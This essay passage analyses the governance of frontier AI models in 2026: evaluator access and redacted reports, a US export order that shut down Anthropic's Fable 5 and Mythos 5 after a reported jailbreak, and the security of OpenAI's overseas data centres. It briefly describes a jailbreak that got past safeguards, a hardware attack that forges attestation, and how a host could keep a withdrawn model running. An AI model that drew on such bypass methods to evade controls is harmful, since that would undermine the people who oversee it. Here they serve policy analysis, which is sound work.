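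The EU has also gained less access than the announcement might suggest. ENISA helps protect Europe's networks, and the announcement did not mention the AI Office, which judges whether Anthropic meets its duties under the Act. The announcement also covered only Mythos 5. Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.1, before the end of that month, and the Commission's statement did not guarantee ENISA access to it. If every new version requires another negotiation, European testers may spend much of their time on models that Anthropic has already replaced.

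### Who decides what the public reads

A country whose officials cannot test a model depends on what other testers publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon made a similar statement. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that in private talks with evaluators, both companies had sought significant control over publication.

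The companies say their concern is trade secrets. In what they call embedded evaluation, outside staff work inside a lab and may learn things that would be very valuable to a competitor. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These precautions are reasonable, but redaction is harder to get right, because a lab's most valuable secrets can also be what a reader needs to judge the risk. For example, an account of how a company made its model much better at research would help both a rival and a regulator.

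The negotiations continued into October. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, space in its offices and access to internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

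In November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to ask about the redactions and request the full report.

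Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). The company declined to share the missing passages, saying they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason to keep information from the public does not justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private.

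Byrne's argument is stronger, at least if his committee can keep the material confidential. Anthropic's concern about helping other developers is serious, and it applies to safety as well as profit, but it is mostly a concern about publication. Having a local office gave Parliament somebody in London to write to, and Parliament got a prompt and fairly candid reply, but not the document. The AI Office might do better with the same request, because it could probably demand the missing passages under Article 91 if it needed them to judge whether Anthropic was complying with the AI Act. It would then have to keep them confidential.

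### Whether one country's test can serve another

Few governments have the resources to test every model, and labs would rather not repeat the same tests for each of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is partly an attempt to address both problems. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. Its members, which include the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea, are developing common approaches to testing and documentation. The network also ran the joint tests in several languages that found automated graders too lenient.

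The network has no models of its own and no power to obtain any. Each member brings whatever access it has negotiated or can compel. The institutes used open-weight chat models in their joint test, so they could run it and publish the results without a lab's permission. They would need much more cooperation from a lab to test an unreleased model and publish the results.

Suppose the British institute finds that a new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the lab plans to sell the model in South Korea. This finding about the model's capabilities should largely apply there too, because the lab serves the same weights in both countries and the biology is the same. The Korean institute therefore has little reason to repeat the whole test.

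A British finding that a model's safeguards work is much less likely to hold in Korea than a finding about its capabilities. The lab may use different filters on the product it sells in Seoul, or may have trained a special version for a Korean customer, and a safeguard that works in English can fail in another language. Even the capability result applies only to the version the British testers saw. If the lab trained the model for another month before release, the Korean institute would need to know, and might want to repeat a sample of the tests. One well-equipped institute could sensibly do the expensive capability testing, while the others check safeguards in their own languages and on the products sold in their countries.

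For that to work, the British institute has to be free to share its findings. The Korean officials would need the test questions, settings and failures as well as the conclusion, but the lab may have supplied its model on condition that the institute not share these. A memorandum could solve this with a clause letting an institute share its full results in confidence with other members of the network. Anthropic's announcements of its four memoranda mention no such clause.

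Politics can also disrupt shared testing. In the American hold of September 2026, one member of the network asked labs to keep their models from another. If the British institute had been testing on behalf of Japan and South Korea at the time, all three countries would have lost early access. Sharing tests saves money, but it leaves other countries dependent on the tester's access, so the larger members have a reason to keep some testing capacity of their own.

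## How the home government can override commitments made abroad

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a legal order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, including Americans. In September the US government asked labs to keep new models from British testers, but did not legally require it.

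### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

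On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, called officials about research by its own staff. The government said it acted because users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and reach hacking abilities that threatened national security. By Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users from both models. Its other models stayed available.

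The government apparently wanted this result. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Regulating by nationality was therefore an odd way to achieve it, because if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could have kept using models whose safeguards the government considered broken.

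In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. According to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, the New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to see the document that caused the alarm as misleading.

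The government blamed the company's response. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly". Another explanation is who had access to Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more and took several days to name them. One of those added was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China.

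Both explanations could be true, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic would have been quicker to act on Amazon's report. But they call for different remedies, because neither improving a weak filter nor removing a suspect customer would solve both problems.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI (the American testing body) and the National Security Agency rejected its first changes, according to the official who spoke to Axios. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again, but only to a list of approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

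Anthropic described the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so programmers outside the United States, in Milan for example, get more refusals as a result of the settlement. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

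Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

- **Early access.** Before the broad release of any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, government testers will get the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- **Information.** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let it test the new safeguards, and share threat reports before publishing them.
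- **Research.** Anthropic will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other labs towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic was already doing some of this work. But Lutnick's letter cited the company's promises as the basis for lifting the controls, and he reserved the right to restore them if Anthropic broke its word, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic therefore has a stronger reason to keep these promises than to honor a memorandum with a foreign ministry, because it can lose its foreign customers if the Commerce Department reimposes the controls.

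### How using a model can count as an export

American export rules apply to technology and software as well as physical goods. Cyber Security News (2026) sets out the four kinds of transaction that the June letter covered:

- An export sends the item out of the United States, for example by copying model weights from California to London.
- A re-export sends it from one foreign country to another.
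- An in-country transfer passes it to someone else within the same foreign country.
- A deemed export takes place inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

Companies can usually look up which items need an export licence, but the Commerce Department can also send an "is informed" letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that, unlike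 licence applications, these letters do not need sign-off from other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that the June letter had no interagency review.

The letter relied on a 2018 statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement that applies to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

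Using a model over the internet is also probably not an export, because the customer sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

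The government's best reply is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code, the version people write, from its object code, the version a computer runs. Yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so, it argues, the possibility of extraction alone should not make access to a model one either.

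Rozenshtein finds the government's legal framework at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That argument supports filtering dangerous answers better than it supports banning every foreign user, unless the filter does not work. Whether the filter worked was the point in dispute.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). An 18-day order can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the department could use the same legal theory again without having had to defend it.

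### London, San Francisco and Sydney

Under the letter, letting a British researcher at Anthropic's London office use either model counted as an export to the UK. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, the researcher could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safe enough for the public.

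The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but its British staff had no such exemption and would have needed a licence under the order to test the repaired version. As a result, people who might have given a second opinion on the new classifier were not involved in developing it.

Giving the model to a Korean engineer who works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa was a deemed export to South Korea, even though she never left the United States. If she had a green card, the order would not have applied to her. If she worked for a startup that used Fable 5, the startup would have had to find out which of its staff were foreign persons and whether any internal tool sent their requests to the model without their knowledge.

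*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70%, and concludes that such a ban locks most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. That conclusion probably overstates the effect, because foreign-born staff who have become citizens or permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. But even a much smaller share could include people a lab needs to fix the fault that worries the government.

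A hospital in Sydney that used Fable 5 to summarise patients' records, for example, would have lost the model without warning at about noon on a Saturday, local time, even though it had done nothing dangerous and had no part in the dispute. It could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, but a hospital should test a replacement before relying on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check their validation procedures and the rules of their sector before moving work to another model.

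In practice, all of them lost access on the same evening, as did their American colleagues. The legal differences between them began to matter only on 26 June, when the government started allowing people to regain access.

### Promises that conflict

Two governments can each want access to the same model before the other gets it. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the White House published on 2 June, invites labs to give the US government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also invites labs to choose those partners together with the government.

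Suppose a lab has promised the British institute early access to a model that will be ready on 1 March and go on sale on 1 April. If American agencies first test it alone for their 30 days, the British testers receive it on 31 March, one day before the public. Unless the lab delays the launch or gets the American agencies to let the two sets of tests overlap, it keeps its promise to Britain only technically. The order doesn't require the lab to put the Americans first, but after June few labs would want to risk doing otherwise.

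A lab may also owe its foreign customers continued service. Commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops providing it because the law requires it to, so the customer bears most of the loss. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but none of its four commitments includes a notice period or equal treatment for foreign customers.

The conflict is sharper when both duties are legally binding. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it. Under an order like June's, the Office's European testers would count as foreign persons. A lab would risk criminal penalties at home if it gave them access without a licence, and a European fine of up to 3% of its turnover if it refused. It would most likely obey its home government, because its executives and most of its staff are in that country, and ask the EU to raise the matter with the US government.

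European officials had to negotiate with the White House in June, before the AI Office had its powers, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article also reports that the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The United States and Britain have cooperated on testing more closely than almost any other pair of countries, but this did not help Britain's request.

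### Reactions in Korea and Europe

Earlier in June, Anthropic had admitted several Korean organisations to Project Glasswing, including Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The order cut them off, according to The Korea Times (2026), though Digital Today's *Anthropic Seoul office faces early test* says work to connect them was still under way.

Five days after the order, Anthropic opened its Seoul office. Nam reports that at the press conference, company officials refused to answer questions about the controls. Digital Today, however, reports that the head of Anthropic's international business said there that he expected a solution within days. He was only slightly optimistic, and neither he nor the new country manager could promise Korean customers anything, because the decision was not up to Anthropic's headquarters.

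Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified SK Telecom as the company whose access the White House had asked Anthropic to revoke, and that Anthropic complied immediately. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that Korea's three main operators denied any connection with the export controls. The evidence behind the suspicion is not public, so neither SK Telecom nor the Korean government could easily rebut it.

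Korean experts mostly drew conclusions about national strategy. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told The Korea Times that Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure its position as a trusted partner. He thought replacing the leading models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult.

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Shamir (2026) writes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that politicians from quite different parties, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for Europe to depend less on foreign AI.

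IAPP's commentary rejects the claim that the United States had turned a "kill switch" on Europe, and treats the episode as a security problem that lacked proper governance. The case of Fable 5 supports this reading, because Americans also lost access and everyone regained it at the same time. Mythos 5 fits less well, because American organisations regained access first and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it until September.

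Some governments looked for other suppliers. Japan's government widened its contacts with OpenAI and Google, according to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, but the Commerce Department could restrict these American companies in the same way. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to open-weight models instead. The Chinese lab Z.ai released one the day after the order, and they describe the release as a response. Training a frontier model takes far longer than a day, so the order affected at most the release's timing and advertising. They are still right that open-weight models offer an alternative, because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has already downloaded.

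### What changed afterwards

The executive order of 2 June was meant to make American reviews more orderly. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days and the NSA director to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

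The framework is still formally voluntary. But in July, a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. One person familiar with the June events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

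For business customers, the main change was in the legal advice they received. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to list every tool that could call a frontier model, find out which foreign nationals could access it, and keep records of when they suspended access and what they used instead. A multinational that follows this advice will know more about its staff's nationalities and have a second model ready.

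### Rules based on ownership

Access to a model can depend on a customer's ownership as well as on nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic tightened its terms of service to exclude companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that such companies could be forced by Chinese law to share data or help intelligence services, and could use its models to build competing ones.

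A Singapore-registered company with a 60% owner in Beijing is therefore ineligible, even if all its staff are Singaporean. It would qualify under a rule based only on the customer's location. OpenAI and Google have reportedly sold to Singapore-registered arms of Chinese firms, so the three labs do not all appear to apply the same rule. Singapore's government has to accept both approaches, although it had no part in choosing either.

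Ownership is easier to check than the nationality of millions of users, because a company has fewer owners than employees and many countries keep registers of them. But an ownership rule would not have settled the dispute over SK Telecom, because the suspicion concerned ties to China, which may mean a supplier, a partner or a minority investor. A parent company could also avoid a 50% threshold by reducing its stake to 49%.

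On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published its own draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

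The Chinese draft restricts remote access less than the American letter does. The hospital in Sydney could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an API, whereas the June order treated such access as an export. The draft could still affect a foreign customer who wanted the Chinese lab to install the model on local servers. Customers who leave American labs because of export controls may therefore face restrictions from another home government, particularly if they need new versions and not just the weights they already have.

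### Whether the home government should have this power

Speed is the best argument for home control. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown. The EU's AI Office would probably have started by requesting documents, and a Korean or Australian ministry could have done little except ask. The home government can also use classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model. If the danger had been as serious as officials believed, the shutdown would have benefited people abroad too, since the hospital in Sydney is more likely to suffer a cyberattack than to launch one.

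Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to how the government imposed the June order. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The order did not meet that standard. The department published no criteria, gave Anthropic no written evidence, and took no comparable action against other models that could apparently find the same flaws. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The ban had also taken a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems.

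The lack of procedure is a bigger problem because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. The June order may have been unrelated, but without published reasons neither Anthropic nor a foreign government could be sure.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create an independent review agency. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then order a temporary remedy. It would have to give written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Under this scheme, Anthropic would probably have trained much the same classifier in June while Fable 5 stayed online.

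Critics worry that AI companies would capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the existing arrangement is easier to capture, because one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the shutdown of another's product. He is right that an agency with published findings would be harder to influence in this way, but it would need far more people than the roughly 30 staff at CAISI, which he wants to build on.

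A statute like this would give foreign users warning and written reasons, but their governments would still have no say in the decision. Rasser suggests that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security reviews, beginning with the members of the international testing network. The allies would then rely on American reviews of American models soon after Washington had cut off their access, and he concedes that many are already looking for ways around the United States.

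## What changes when models run in data centres abroad

A data centre gives its host country a kind of power over a lab that an office does not. A chip needs a model's weights in memory to run it, so a lab that serves a model from Abu Dhabi normally has to keep a copy of the weights there. The host's police can enter the building, its courts can order the operator to hand over machines, and its intelligence service can recruit a technician. A lab that loses control of a data centre may therefore lose the model, whereas losing a sales office would lose it some customers. A government that has watched the United States switch off a model may want one running on its own soil, but that would not have helped much in June, because the American order covered foreign users wherever the servers were.

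### Training, serving and storing data

The exposure depends on what the lab does at the site. Storing customer data there does not put the model's weights at risk. If a Korean bank's conversations with a model were stored in Seoul while the model ran in Texas, Korean courts could obtain the conversations but not the weights. American authorities could probably obtain the conversations too, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored.

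Serving a model abroad puts its finished weights in the host country, along with users' questions and the model's answers while they are being processed. Training a model there also exposes the training code and the copies of the unfinished model that the system regularly saves, which usually lack the safeguards that labs add late in training. A thief who took the code could learn how to build both this model and the next one. OpenAI has presented its foreign sites mainly as places to serve users.

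### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help other governments build data centres in their countries, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI also offered to set up a start-up fund with each partner. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, which began in Texas. OpenAI's first goal was ten projects.

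OpenAI's security statement for the programme lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as a guiding principle. The five largest AI data centres by power are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them with satellite images and permits. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts (MW).

By January 2026 the programme had expanded beyond data centres. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced new work on education, health, job skills, disaster response and cybersecurity. Estonia, Greece and Kazakhstan were among the first education partners. A country can get these services without hosting model weights on its territory.

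### Abu Dhabi, Britain and Norway

The table compares three of the sites, using OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) and *Introducing Stargate Norway*. NBC DFW is the source for who will run the Emirati cluster, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* is the source for who owns its chips.

| | Abu Dhabi | Britain | Narvik, Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | G42 builds the site and probably owns the chips | Nscale, a British company, supplies the capacity | Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker, half each |
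| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Nscale | Nscale |
| OpenAI models on site | None named | None named | None |
| Offer to the host | ChatGPT "nationwide"; computing for government, health care and energy | Local computing for public services, finance and national security; AI training for workers | Computing capacity |
| Planned size | 200 MW in 2026, then 1,000 MW | 8,000 chips, perhaps 31,000 later | 230 MW, perhaps 290 MW more |
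| Status in December 2026 | First 200 MW built, not yet in service | OpenAI paused it in April | Microsoft rents capacity instead |

Of the Stargate sites in the UAE, Britain and Norway, only the Emirati one has gone ahead for OpenAI. The company paused the British site because of electricity prices and copyright rules, and gave no date for resuming, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI never concluded an agreement with Nscale for the Norwegian site. Announcing a Stargate site in a country is therefore weak evidence that a lab's weights will ever be there.

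The operator's nationality is also a poor guide to which country's authorities control the site. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent $45 billion of computing capacity over six years from Nscale, a British company, but the campus is in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). A British court could give Nscale orders, but the police at the campus would be American.

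In Abu Dhabi, G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings and started testing their equipment before regular use (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the same milestone on 8 December. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a quarter of what OpenAI has at its Texas site. It expects the Abu Dhabi site to reach its full 1,000 MW in January 2028.

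This cluster is the first part of a planned campus five times as large. G42 leads the project, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. If the government gave the company a security order, he would therefore have influence in both the government and the company.

### Conditions on the chips

The UAE could not build the campus without American permission to import the chips. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that only large American cloud companies and approved providers may use the campus's computing power. The two governments also promised to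 check customers' identities more strictly and to stop anyone from diverting the technology.

These conditions mostly guard against Chinese access to the chips. They would make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips through a front company, or for anyone to re-export them. They barely address what the Emirati government may demand from a model running in Abu Dhabi.

US export approvals give Washington continuing influence because the chips arrive in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Epoch AI cites reports of a larger arrangement for 100,000 advanced chips a year. By its estimate, the full cluster needs eight times as much computing power as the first two buildings, so a government that upset Washington in 2027 could be left with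 a mostly empty campus. Washington has less influence over chips that have already arrived, because it can refuse to replace them but can't easily take them back.

### Security against the landlord

OpenAI published its security promises for these sites in May 2025. It says that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it will monitor anyone who has access. It promises "hardware-backed security", encryption, and protection against insiders, physical intrusion and supply-chain tampering. It also says it will assess the risks before deploying a new model, and accepts that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations.

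That last promise matters most for safety policy because it links a model's location to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could keep a newer model in Texas while serving an older one from Abu Dhabi. But it has not said which capabilities would rule out which sites, so the promise leaves the company a great deal of discretion.

In broad terms, hardware-backed security keeps a model's weights encrypted on disk and on the network, so somebody who steals the disks cannot read them. Before a server can load the weights, its chips must prove cryptographically that they are genuine and running approved software, a step called attestation. A key server, which the lab can keep in another country, then releases the decryption key.

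The method is weaker against people who control the data centre. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. They used the keys to forge attestations, including those used to protect work on Nvidia's AI chips. A state with its own engineers and unlimited time in the building could presumably do at least as well.

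The labs' own frameworks offer a way to judge how much protection is enough. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and many insiders, level 4 most operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. Google DeepMind adopted this scale, and in 2025 it recommended level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons and level 4 only for models that could fully automate AI research. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most corporate spies, but not sophisticated state attacks aimed specifically at the company.

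A host government that wants the weights is that kind of attacker, and it already has a way into the building. A lab could therefore meet its published security standard at a foreign site and still be unprotected against the state most able to reach the machines. OpenAI's statement, which is meant to attract governments, unsurprisingly gives no RAND level and does not list the host government among the threats.

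### What outsiders can check

Anyone who can afford satellite images can check whether a building exists and roughly how much power it could use. But Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of the Emirati site dates from November 2025, so the only evidence that the buildings are finished is the developer's statement. The Commerce Department can check chip deliveries against its licences, but it does not have to publish what it finds.

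Outsiders cannot verify promises to protect the weights because they can't see who has access, where OpenAI keeps the keys, or whether it reviewed a model before sending it to Abu Dhabi. OpenAI could let them check some of this without helping an attacker. It could publish a list of the models at each site, with the date of each risk review, and have an independent auditor confirm that no one in the host country can release a key on their own.

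### The host orders the model to keep running

Suppose a lab has served a model from a data centre in a Gulf country for a year, and that country's hospitals and ministries depend on it. Headquarters then discovers that the model can help novices make biological weapons and withdraws it worldwide, but the host government orders the local operator to keep it running for six more months.

The operator will probably obey the host government's order, because its staff and property are in the country. The lab's contract may let it suspend any model, but arbitrators in London or Paris would take months to award damages, and the operator could probably cite the order as an excuse. The contracts for the real sites are not public. The US government could hold back the next shipment of chips, which might eventually persuade the host but would not stop the model that week.

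How long a data centre abroad can run a model without headquarters' approval depends on how often its servers need a new key. If every server needs one each day, the last server will stop within 24 hours of headquarters ceasing to send them. If a server needs a key only when it starts, the operator can disconnect the site from outside networks and keep the model running until the servers crash or lose power, possibly for weeks. If the safety classifiers run in another country, the model might then keep running without them.

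The host can reasonably object to daily authorisation, because a broken undersea cable or a fault at the lab's headquarters would cut its hospitals off from the model. It may have paid for a local site to avoid that. It might ask for authorisations that last 30 days, but then it could keep running the model for up to 30 days after the lab withdrew permission. This problem seems hard to avoid, because an authorisation long enough to keep the model running through an outage also keeps it running after a withdrawal.

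A secret order to provide access is harder to resist by technical means. If the government wants a journalist's conversations, whoever holds the records and their keys can hand them over, even if the weights are encrypted. The best protection is not to keep the records. Liberal democracies issue such orders too. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple in secret to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from users in Britain.

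If OpenAI and Oracle manage the Abu Dhabi cluster as planned, an order to G42 might give access only to buildings and locked machines. But OpenAI and Oracle employees on site would still be subject to Emirati law, which is a good reason to require approval from someone outside the country for every key.

### Whether such sites are worth the risk

Resilience is the most practical argument for running models in data centres abroad, and attacks in the Gulf have already tested it. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, people familiar with the plans said the UAE would probably spread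 the rest of the campus across the country and was considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 says work is going as planned.

Spreading out the campus would make it harder for missiles to destroy, but it would also put the model weights in more buildings, each with its own guards and technicians. A lab that relies on the host's air defences would also find it hard to treat the host as a threat.

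Some customers benefit from local control of data. OpenAI intended its British site for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services and national security. A ministry that keeps its records in its own country can apply its own rules on who may see them. But it depends on an American company for the model, and OpenAI's limits on local versions still apply.

OpenAI also argues that these partnerships help the United States counter China's influence, as Axios reported at the launch. The Emirati deal gives this some support, because the UAE gave up AI ties with China to get the chips. But *OpenAI, Oracle to Help UAE Develop Massive Data Center* (Hawkins, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025) reports that some officials in Washington worried about moving American AI capabilities offshore.

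The host country can also gain influence over the lab. MGX, an Emirati investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, invested in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 and planned to invest in Stargate. If OpenAI wants to withdraw a model from Abu Dhabi, it will have to disappoint a host that is also an investor. OpenAI says "democratic AI" includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, yet its first partner in the programme was a hereditary monarchy. OpenAI has more to lose there than in a country where it only has subscribers, though that doesn't prove it would give way.

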